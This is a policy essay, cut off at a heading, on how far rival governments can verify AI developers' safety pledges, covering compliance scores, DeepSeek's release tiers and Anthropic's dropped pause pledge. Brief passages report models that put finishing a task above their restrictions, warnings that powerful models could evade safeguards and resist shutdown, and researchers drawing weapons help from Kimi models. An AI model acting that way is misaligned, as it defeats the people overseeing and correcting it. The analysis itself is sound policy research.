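OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). IBM was the only other company to score above 50%. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, but it had signed only in July 2024, which left it five months to publish anything before the cut-off.

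The average score was a little over half, but the reported figure varies slightly. The published paper gives 53.3% in its results section and 54% in its abstract, and the journal's web page gives 52%. The 16 individual scores average 52.5%.

Companies scored much higher on some pledges than on others. All 16 described what their models can do, which, as Wang and colleagues point out, the market already rewards. Scores for marking AI-made sound and images averaged 92.2%, partly because companies without models that generate them got the points automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 83.9%. Scores for paying outsiders to report flaws averaged 34.4%, and half the companies scored zero.

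Foreign governments have the most reason to care about the promise to red-team models for weapons, hacking and loss-of-control risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could point to red-teaming that covered every danger on the White House's list. They were also the only companies with public evidence of sharing confidential information with the US government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly.

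Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but only five companies scored above zero and none met more than two of the three indicators, so the average cannot exceed about 21%.) Companies have a decent excuse for disclosing so little, since a detailed account of their defences would help thieves. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

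A zero in this study means the team found no adequate public document. Only the commitment on public reports requires companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven and still scored badly. The method can also overstate compliance. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

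The scores are therefore a poor measure of conduct, but they reasonably reflect what a foreign ministry can learn without spies. Beijing can't read OpenAI's internal test logs, so a promise that a company keeps entirely in private does nothing to reassure it. It makes sense to count silence as failure when judging what outsiders can verify, but silence doesn't show that a company did no testing.

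It is also unclear whether signing changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe frontier development, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. These gaps would be consistent with careful companies signing early and not changing their behavior. The study cannot rule this out because it has no baseline from before the pledge.

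The White House made the pledge harder to avoid when the second group of companies joined. The pledge had originally covered only models more powerful than the industry's best, so a company in second place could argue that the testing duty never applied to it. The new version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has tracked whether each company kept this promise. The table compares the institute's entries from November 2025 with those in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026. Zhipu is now called Z.ai.

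| Seoul signatory | Framework in November 2025 | Framework in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published, substantially implemented by its own account | The same |
| OpenAI | Published, implementation in progress | The same |
| Google DeepMind | Published, extent of implementation unclear | Published, implementation in progress |
| Meta | Published, extent of implementation unclear | Published, substantially implemented |
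| xAI | Published, substantially implemented by its own account | Published, implementation in progress |
| Z.ai | Published, implementation in progress | Not published |
| Mistral | Not assessed | Not published |

The 2025 entry showing a framework for Z.ai was most likely a mistake. The later index lists the company as having none, as does METR's separate tally of signatories, and Z.ai probably didn't withdraw one between the two editions. A rival that relied on the first table would have credited a Chinese company with keeping a promise it had apparently not kept.

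In 2025 the institute relied on xAI's own survey response for the claim of substantial implementation. In 2026 xAI did not respond, and the institute judged that no procedure connected a crossed threshold to a decision about release. A framework without such a procedure fulfills the Seoul promise to publish but provides no means of carrying out the promise to stop.

Seven outside experts graded the companies' safety frameworks for the 2026 index. They gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D, Z.ai a D- and Mistral an F. The institute complained that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. These gaps matter because the Seoul text calls for thresholds whose breach can be assessed.

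These grades are limited evidence because they are expert judgements, the institute has a cause to promote, and the table covers only seven of the 20 signatories. Their main advantage is that the same people judged American, Chinese and European companies using the same questions. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, one company from each region, received failing grades overall. The top four companies were all American or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned. Washington could fairly say that the best public records belong to companies on its side, but xAI is an exception to any claim that American companies keep their promises and Chinese ones don't.

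### Late reports and the dispute over early access

A company can publish a framework once, but it has to test and report on every new model, and even companies with good scores have faced criticism over this. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, which summarises the model's capabilities and test results, about three weeks later. In August 2025 Time magazine reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google said it was honouring its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks.

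Both claims could be true. The Seoul text includes a pledge to be open about testing but sets no deadline for reports, so a late model card is hard to call a clear breach. But a late report is much less useful to a foreign government, which can no longer take precautions before the model is in use.

An older dispute concerns access for government testers. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government announced that leading companies had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to their forthcoming models, and that Anthropic had released its latest models without giving the institute access first. Google DeepMind had come closest to providing early access. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice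 idea but very difficult to implement.

The summit's published statement described such testing as a shared plan and didn't oblige any company to hand over a particular model. So the companies may have disappointed the British government without breaking a promise that anyone could hold them to. Even so, five months after the summit, Britain was still waiting for most of the access it thought it had secured. Beijing would presumably get even less, since Britain is a close American ally, had hosted the summit and had built an institute to do the testing.

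### What the Chinese signatories disclosed

The AIIA commitments have had one organised round of disclosure. According to CAICT's January 2026 research report, 22 companies had signed by then, up from 17 at the start. In July 2025, 18 companies published 43 examples of their work under the six commitments, which CAICT put on a public website. The topics included safety team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans.

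The signatories of the White House commitments never reported together in a common format, so the Chinese pledge has done better in that respect. But 18 companies gave only 43 examples, about 2.4 each, whereas one from every company under every commitment would have made 108. The companies also chose their own examples and were asked for typical good practice, so they would not have submitted failures.

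CAICT wrote that testing and work with third parties could in future ensure that the disclosures are true and have practical effect, which implies that nobody had yet established this systematically. CAICT is also not independent, since it drafted the pledge and its report thanks the signatories Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile for guidance and support.

The report gives some examples of what companies are doing. The speech-technology company iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. Tencent has built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI component for known flaws. China Mobile has issued internal guidance on AI risks. If the descriptions are accurate, these are real efforts, and they match the AIIA text's emphasis on data and infrastructure. But Washington can learn very little from them about whether a model could help someone make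 a weapon.

CAICT has also run its own tests. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes CAICT's July 2025 assessment of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. One model was rated "controllable" risk, three low risk and nine medium risk, so the other two apparently did worse. However, most of the results CAICT reports are anonymous, so readers usually can't match a bad result to the company that made the pledge.

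### Two verdicts on the Chinese companies

In October 2025, three months after those disclosures, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. They also noted that DeepSeek was missing from the 2025 China framework. A reader commented below the article that this was highly misleading. The reader said the framework was a plan for future work that companies had not yet had a chance to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original pledge.

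The two sides were partly talking about different promises. Zhipu had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework with thresholds, and MiniMax and 01.AI made the same promise when they later joined the Seoul commitments. Examples of good practice on a CAICT website do not fulfill that promise. DeepSeek had never signed the Seoul commitments, so it could not break them. It had signed the AIIA commitments, which ask for less, and its disclosure goes some way toward meeting them. An American official who treated the two pledges as the same would judge DeepSeek too harshly and might judge Zhipu too leniently.

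Elmgren and colleagues describe how the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks and then tested Chinese and foreign models against it. The framework came closer than any other Chinese document in 2025 to what the Seoul signatories had promised, but the laboratory had not signed the Seoul pledge or, at least at first, the AIIA one. The list of signatories was therefore a bad guide to which Chinese organisations were doing this work.

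Since then, commercial developers have been slow to follow. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mas avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek released a policy on 3 December 2026 tying public downloads of its future advanced models to risk assessments. Again, a company outside the Seoul pledge acted before Chinese companies that had signed it.

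### 857 releases and 31 results

The largest count of Chinese safety disclosures comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California. It examined 857 models that nine developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express lists the developers as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result specific to the model for 31 of the 857, or 3.6%. Only nine models, or 1.1%, had that result available by launch. For 813 models, it found no safety disclosure of any kind.

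According to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026), SemiAnalysis counted a model as having a safety result only if the company reported a number or a substantive conclusion about matters such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had tested the model did not qualify. A result for a main model also did not count for its smaller versions, so if a company released a model in ten sizes and reported a result only for the main one, the other nine would count as having none. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by these rates, because the companies name and number their versions differently.

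The 3.6% figure doesn't measure compliance with the AIIA commitments. The count begins three years before the companies made those commitments, and it includes 116 research models and 741 meant for products. Two of the developers, Moonshot and StepFun, were not among the first 17 signatories. The pledge also doesn't clearly oblige anyone to publish a safety result for each model, so a company could run every test it had promised and still appear among the 813.

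The headline figure also can't show that Chinese companies are worse than American ones, because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for the United States. Leading American developers publish long reports for some major launches, but their rate across all models since 2021, including small and specialised ones, is unknown and surely well below 100%.

SemiAnalysis also found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model along with public tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. Small variants can't explain this, since the finding concerns the most capable models. It is more useful to Washington than the previous finding because it covers the dangers most likely to cross a border.

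In December 2025, a year after DeepSeek promised to red-team its models before releasing them, it published V3.2 with open weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the model's documentation did not mention any safety tests before release. According to the article, V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, and DeepSeek might have run tests without disclosing them. But the article also argued that DeepSeek's silence strengthened the case of Americans who want to race China and of those who want tighter controls on chip exports.

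### What partial compliance tells a rival

How much a missing report should worry a foreign government depends on how often companies that do test also publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks a company is 60% likely to have tested a model for dangerous capabilities. If 80% of companies that test publish their results, and the company publishes nothing, the government's estimate should fall to

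(0.60 × 0.20) / (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 1) = 0.12 / 0.52 ≈ 23%

If only 5% of companies that test publish, the estimate hardly moves, going from 60% to about 59%.

Leading American companies tend to publish safety reports and most Chinese companies seem not to, so a missing report is more informative about an American company. When Google is late with a model card, Beijing has some reason to be suspicious, because Google normally publishes one. When a Chinese developer publishes nothing, Washington learns almost nothing new about that developer, though it may still have good reason for a low opinion of Chinese testing in general. This hurts any Chinese company that does test carefully, since from abroad it looks the same as one that doesn't. That company has a lot to gain by publishing, if it cares what Washington thinks.

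Partial compliance is better evidence about particular companies than about countries. Chinese officials can see that Anthropic and OpenAI have tested for the dangers on the White House's list, and can give them some credit without extending it to xAI. The American signatories' average score of 53% is less useful, because it does not reassure a rival government worried about one reckless developer. The careful companies may also have scored well for doing what they would have done without the pledges.

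A good record on reporting is also weak evidence that a company will keep its promise to stop. Writing a framework takes some staff time and may cause some embarrassment, but a company that holds back a finished model could lose its lead. Many companies that would write a framework might therefore refuse to hold back a model. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave its highest overall grades to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but reported that all four had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally.

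## Could a foreign government tell whether a pledge is being kept?

A foreign government can easily count published safety frameworks, but will find it much harder to check whether a company is keeping its framework's promise to stop if a model turns out to be too dangerous, because the company itself usually defines the danger, runs the test, judges the result and decides what to publish.

Suppose a company promises not to release a model that gives "serious help" to someone making a biological weapon. Its staff decide that serious help means doubling a novice's chance of success. They test the model with volunteers doing harmless stand-in tasks, find that it raises their chance of success by 60%, and release it with a one-line statement that it stayed below the threshold. The company may have been honest, but another honest company might have set the threshold at 50% and withheld the model.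 A foreign official who has only the one-line statement can't tell how strict the company was, or even whether it ran the test.

### Who decides under each pledge

Seoul signatories set their own threshold for "intolerable" risk, and no clause in AGORA's copy of the text gives an outsider the job of deciding whether a model has reached it. Companies must explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public are involved in their assessments, but a company could meet this requirement by saying that none of them are.

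AIIA signatories define their own "realistic" risk baselines, and AGORA's copy of the pledge does not explicitly require them to publish the baselines or the test results. A US official would therefore have to find out Tencent's baseline before checking whether the company had stayed within it.

The 2026 accord brings in an outside auditor to assess whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the company decides what the controls are meant to do. If it designed a monitor to catch only the crudest hacking attempts, and the monitor catches them, the auditor can truthfully report that it works. The company also need not publish the report, so a rival government might never see it.

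Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the AI auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer, since her firm sells accredited AI assurance, but the question is fair because a company that dislikes one auditor's standards can presumably hire another.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States judged the accord by the legal standard for the committee's own agreements with companies, which must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The official objected that the accord's signatories merely "believe" each company "should" have the four layers of control, a statement nobody could prove false. That is slightly harsh, because the signatories also write at the end that their companies are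 committed to the measures, but a rival would still have no way to check whether the companies keep that commitment.

### DeepSeek's policy, seen from Washington

The policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026 is far more specific than the AIIA pledge it signed two years earlier. The public document is a summary, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, so there is presumably a longer internal version. The summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model through its website and API (the connection other programs use to reach it) and whether to publish the weights for download.

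TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describe how a decision about weights works:

1. DeepSeek tests the model in all four areas without the safeguards that protect its online service, since those safeguards don't travel with the downloaded files.
2. In each area, it compares the model with rival systems. A model weaker than the best open-weight model is in tier L1. One that matches or beats the best open-weight model, but not the global frontier, is in L2. One that matches or beats the frontier is in L3.
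3. An L1 model can go out after an ordinary safety evaluation. An L2 model also needs an analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, extra safeguards and the approval of its ethics committee.
4. DeepSeek will not publish the weights of an L3 model unless the analysis finds a sufficient margin of safety between the remaining risk and the red line, and DeepSeek documents that margin internally.

If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, as 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reported.

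The tiers depend on what rivals have done, so the same model can change tier without becoming any safer. On a hypothetical hacking test scored out of 100, the best open-weight model scores 50 in January and the best model of any kind scores 80, so a DeepSeek model that scores 60 is in L2. By December those top scores have risen to 65 and 90, so a model that scores 60 is now in L1 and needs no red-line analysis.

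DeepSeek has a reasonable argument for the lower boundary. Once somebody has published a better hacking tool, withholding a worse one protects few people. The argument is weaker at the upper boundary, where models are compared with ones that developers may keep behind access controls. Publishing a slightly weaker model for anybody to download can still do harm, even if a more powerful closed model exists. The policy takes some account of this danger, since L2 models still need a red-line analysis.

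An American official trying to check the policy would be in roughly this position:

| DeepSeek's promise | What Washington can see | What it would need access to | What it couldn't establish even then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all four areas with service safeguards off | Results of its own tests, once the weights are public | DeepSeek's test records | Whether the testers really tried to bring out the worst behaviour |
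| Assign a tier in each area | Roughly where the model stands against its rivals | The comparison models and scores DeepSeek used | Whether DeepSeek picked the comparison to get a lower tier |
| Record a safety margin for an L3 model | That the weights are public | The red-line analysis and its date | Whether its authors believed it |
| Get committee approval for L2 and L3 weights | DeepSeek's description of the committee | Minutes and votes | Whether members would block a very profitable release |
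| Withhold a model that fails | That a model is available online but not for download | The reason | Whether DeepSeek has other models, or has privately given somebody a copy |

The third row is the most important. The US government could download a new DeepSeek model, find that it equals the best American systems at hacking, and conclude that it belongs in L3. But that wouldn't show a breach, because DeepSeek may publish an L3 model if it has documented a margin of safety. The document needed to check this is in DeepSeek's files. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), from a Bulgarian news site, quotes DeepSeek as saying that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, so an American expert who read the file might still disagree with a Chinese one.

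The experts who make the decision also work for DeepSeek. According to Liu, the ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams including safety, legal, models and products. It can invite outside experts when necessary, but an invitation does not make an expert independent or free to publish a dissent.

Washington could still catch a gross violation. If a model that DeepSeek had published gave an amateur detailed and accurate help with a nerve agent, it would be hard to believe that an honest analysis had found a comfortable margin. But by then other people would have downloaded the weights. Transformer reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, turned out after release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material, and that copies kept circulating after the model was withdrawn.

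### Google DeepMind's framework, seen from Beijing

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also leaves room for judgement relative to rivals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* surveys version 3.0 alongside other company policies. The framework is built around critical capability levels, which are thresholds for particular dangerous abilities. According to an unofficial summary, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a model below these levels can be released with baseline precautions. If a model reaches one, Google DeepMind judges whether the safeguards are proportionate. These include security measures to stop people stealing the weights and deployment measures to stop users misusing the model.

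Beijing can read the framework and any model card that Google publishes, and it can see when a model comes out. Chinese testers with API access can also measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests and how easily they can trick it. Google DeepMind itself considers refusal rates and the likelihood of users getting around the safeguards, among other things, so these tests check part of its work.

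But the testers would examine the model with its safeguards on. If it refused to help with a cyberattack, they couldn't tell whether it lacked the skill or a filter was blocking it. To find out, they would need the model without those safeguards and Google DeepMind's internal argument that the remaining risk was acceptable.

Security is even harder to check. According to the summary, Google DeepMind can treat its security as adequate if it matches or exceeds that of its peers. Beijing can't inspect the defences of Google or its peers, so it can't make that comparison. Google could hardly allow an inspection, since it would show Chinese officials how to get past its defences.

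However much it tested Google's public model, Beijing also couldn't tell whether the company was using a more capable model internally, or whether an American agency had one.

Washington can therefore learn more about what Chinese models can do once they are released, while Beijing has more published information about American ones. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* makes the first point on China's behalf, citing Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, who observed that outsiders have more opportunity to scrutinise open-weight models than closed ones. Fangcun had just published an independent assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1, which found large safety improvements but also cases in which the model prioritised finishing a task over following its restrictions.

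Under its new policy, DeepSeek has promised to withhold the weights of a dangerous model. This precaution would also make the company harder to check, because Washington would lose its best means of examining that model.

### What else shows from abroad

Foreign governments can sometimes test a specific claim of restraint. Actualno reported that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking abilities. If the weights are public, American researchers can test the models' hacking abilities and see whether further training restores them. Outsiders can also find failures that a company hasn't announced. Mint reported that Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons.

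A foreign government can also see that a launch has been delayed, at least if the company had announced a date, but it usually can't see why. DeepSeek's policy has the same problem. If its next model is available online but not for download, the ethics committee may have rejected a downloadable release, or DeepSeek may have wanted customers to pay for access.

A foreign government can see little of the safety work that a company keeps internal. DeepSeek's testing of its models for frontier risks became public in September 2025 only through an unnamed source, cited in South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*. Experts cited by DIGITIMES said Chinese firms keep such evaluations quiet because Beijing is watchful about AI's dangers and the firms don't want to damage market confidence. Sarah Sun, of the Singapore non-profit AI Governance Exchange,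 said publishing risk reports helps American companies raise money. If they are right, part of the difference in disclosure comes from what investors and officials reward, and that part is poor evidence of which companies test more carefully.

Training in progress is just as hard to see. Liu reports that OpenAI described pausing internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November 2026 to January 2027 for safety reasons. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. If both accounts are true, these are expensive acts of restraint that a rival would want to see. But Beijing knows about them from the American companies' own statements. Satellite pictures or electricity use might show that a data centre was busy, but not whether it was training a new model or answering customers' questions.

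### What *anquan* covers

Even if the US government could read every test a Chinese company had run, it would still need to know what the tests were for. *Anquan*, the word in the title of the AIIA commitments, means both safety and security. In English, "AI safety" usually refers to preventing accidents and harmful behaviour, and "security" to protection against attackers. In Chinese official usage, *anquan* can also cover the political security of the state.

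The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, warned in 2025 against an "imagined convergence" between Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety. Its main evidence was a set of standards from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which must approve a model before its public launch in the country. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. They cover 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values." Ten of the first 17 AIIA signatories contributed to the standards.

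These standards also use the term "red-teaming", which appears in the AIIA pledge. A Chinese company could therefore work hard to check that its model gives the approved answer about Taiwan, call that red-teaming for *anquan*, and believe it had kept its promise. The China Media Project asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and praised the government's efforts instead, while Alibaba's suggested some programmes along with government-sponsored ones.

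Others see Chinese and international concerns converging. According to the China Media Project, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that Chinese policy documents have begun to use the ambiguous term for international concerns as well, including existential risks. Anthropic's Jack Clark went further, writing that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

The China Media Project is right that the word alone proves very little, but its evidence comes from state content rules, which exist alongside other safety work. More recent documents support Sheehan's reading. Three of DeepSeek's four risk areas would have been on an American safety researcher's list in 2023. Actualno reports that in September 2026 a Chinese standards committee warned for the first time that the most powerful models could get around their safeguards and resist shutdown.

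One company can use *anquan* in both senses. CSET's translation of a Chinese safety standard for generative AI lists DeepSeek among its drafters, alongside Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. Because a claim to have tested for *anquan* could mean almost anything, an official in Washington would do better to look for the particular danger that a company says it tested for. Somebody could in principle check a company's claim that it tested whether its model helps people make pathogens.

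### Who could look inside

If outsiders can't see enough to judge whether a company is keeping its pledge, the company could give an auditor access. Proposals range from a short audit of one system to continuous monitoring that would work even if the company tried to deceive its auditor. To tell a rival government much that it doesn't already know from published reports, the auditor would have to see a good deal of confidential information, including test records, unprotected models and some of what the company uses internally.

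Several kinds of organisation could check whether a company is keeping its pledge: commercial auditors such as Desai's firm, non-profits such as METR, research companies such as Fangcun, or government bodies. The first three may depend on the developer for fees or access. Government bodies have more power to demand the truth, but a rival government has more reason to distrust what they report.

In June 2026, for example, President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop a framework for examining models before release. De Mooy (2026) explains that developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days and that the group has no duty to disclose how it assesses the models. Fortune (2026) reported that participation is voluntary and that the White House was keeping the framework secret.

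The NSA may be very good at judging whether a model can break into computers, since breaking into foreign computers is part of its job. Beijing would doubt the agency's findings for the same reason. If the NSA found a dangerous hacking ability, it might want the company to remove that ability from the public version but keep it available to American spies, and Beijing would see neither the test nor the result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* adds that the framework reportedly excludes open-source models, so it covers closed ones, which Beijing is least able to test for itself.

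Washington could raise similar objections to CAICT, which would be checking a pledge it drafted itself. The Seoul text doesn't solve the problem either. It refers to evaluation by independent third parties, home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate", so a company's own government has a say in which other official testers count.

A national evaluator is more believable when it reports something that embarrasses its own side. If CAICT named a leading Chinese model and said it gave dangerous help with pathogens, Washington would have little reason to suspect a cover-up. A favorable report from CAICT or the NSA on its own country's models would be much less convincing.

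The best evidence is a result that the rival can reproduce. Washington doesn't have to trust Fangcun about an open-weight DeepSeek model, because American researchers can download it and repeat the tests. For closed models, the nearest equivalent would be a test that both governments agree on, run on the company's premises by testers both accept. The testers could report only whether the model had crossed the threshold, which would protect most of the company's secrets. Neither the accord nor the AIIA pledge provides for anything like this.

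### Why companies want thresholds that can move

Companies can seriously answer the complaint about self-set thresholds by saying that nobody yet knows where the right ones are. The Seoul text lets signatories change their approach because of "the evolving state of the science". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* similarly argues that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete, and that developers know things about their systems that regulators may not. A test that picked out the dangerous models in 2024 may be useless once every leading model passes it. A company that had to keep using that test could keep its pledge and still miss the real danger.

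This is a good reason to let thresholds change, but not to keep them vague or secret. A company could name the test and the passing score before testing, have an outsider confirm the result, and publish its reasons if it later changes the threshold. The Seoul signatories have already promised to publish their reasons for such changes.

DeepSeek could do something similar with its internally documented margin. Before releasing an L3 model, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its red-line analysis, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered it. The analysis would stay secret, but if an inspector later gained access, DeepSeek could prove that it had written the document before the release and not changed it since. The inspector would still have to judge whether the analysis was any good.

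## How easily can a company rewrite or drop its pledge?

Seoul signatories can edit their safety frameworks without asking one another or the governments that organised the summit. They can move a threshold wherever they like, even if they publish their reasons. A company can therefore greatly weaken its promise to stop and remain a signatory.

A company can get out of a promise in four ways. It can withdraw the promise openly. It can keep the promise but rewrite the policy that sets out what it requires, for instance to test less often. It can add an escape clause that applies if a competitor behaves worse. Or it can let the promise lapse without telling anyone. For a foreign government, these differ mainly in how much warning it gets. It will know about an open withdrawal, but it may go on relying on a promise that has lapsed silently.

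### Anthropic's early revisions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented example because the company numbers its versions and logs the changes. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. The company pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause, which made the pledge somewhat more believable.

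The pledge survived the next three versions, but related duties changed. The first version called for tests at least every three months. Anthropic (2026) records in its public log of the policy that it finished one round three days late. The October 2024 version then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two more examples. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, because it thought this added needless complexity. In May 2025, the same month it began using its ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand theft by employees who could get access to the systems that process model weights. It reasoned that there were too few such employees to change the risk from biological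 weapons much.

Each change has a defensible reason, and Anthropic published all of them. But a Chinese official reading the log would notice that Anthropic eased two of the duties just as they became inconvenient, one after a missed deadline and the other as the standard was about to apply.

### The end of the pledge to pause

In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contained the words "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no general pledge of that kind. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

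If a model could help a well-funded team of experts make a pathogen far worse than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves could cause such a catastrophe with it. For its own models of this kind, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its present ones, applied to more uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting the threat. If Anthropic couldn't protect such a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service, its old policy pointed towards a pause, while the new one would usually let it continue.

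Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped, and it thought one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels alone.

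The policy relies mainly on a collective-action argument. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported.

Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It withdrew the pledge because it expected that keeping it would one day become too burdensome, so a rival never got to see whether Anthropic would keep the pledge when doing so was hard.

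The change also affected the Seoul commitments, although Anthropic did not have to remove its name from them. Every Seoul signatory promised to stop if it could not keep a model's risk below the threshold it had set. Anthropic now says it can't make that kind of promise alone for the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic could argue that the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why publicly, which it did at length. But a foreign official who looked only at the list of signatories would not know anything had changed.

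### What its defenders and critics concluded

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to accept most of it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use an escape clause that had been in a footnote since the policy's second version. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, which they thought was the most honest option. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

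By their account, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige it to adopt very costly safeguards or to pause. This matters to foreign governments because a promise to stop can make a company's own test results less trustworthy. Under the new policy, Anthropic can admit that a model is dangerous without having to stop, and it has promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. These reports also cover internal models that add significant risk beyond the public ones, which is information foreign governments have mostly lacked.

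In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi agrees that admitting the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later. But thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people relied on, and made trust harder between AI companies and between companies and governments. Thezvi quotes another critic, Oliver Habryka, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to change course. When someone complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, had replied that they were very clear and pointed to the bold type on the second page.

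The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and Habryka called the old policy unworkable. If they are right, a Chinese official who believed the bold type between 2023 and 2026 was overestimating the pledge all along. The official should probably discount similar promises by other companies, including those that nobody has withdrawn.

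Anthropic revises its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) often, so a government that wants to follow it has to keep rereading it. By 8 July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, the fifth version in less than five months. Some of the changes strengthened it. In April, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside its board, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports. But Anthropic can change the policy without any outsider's agreement. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

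### OpenAI's clause on competitors

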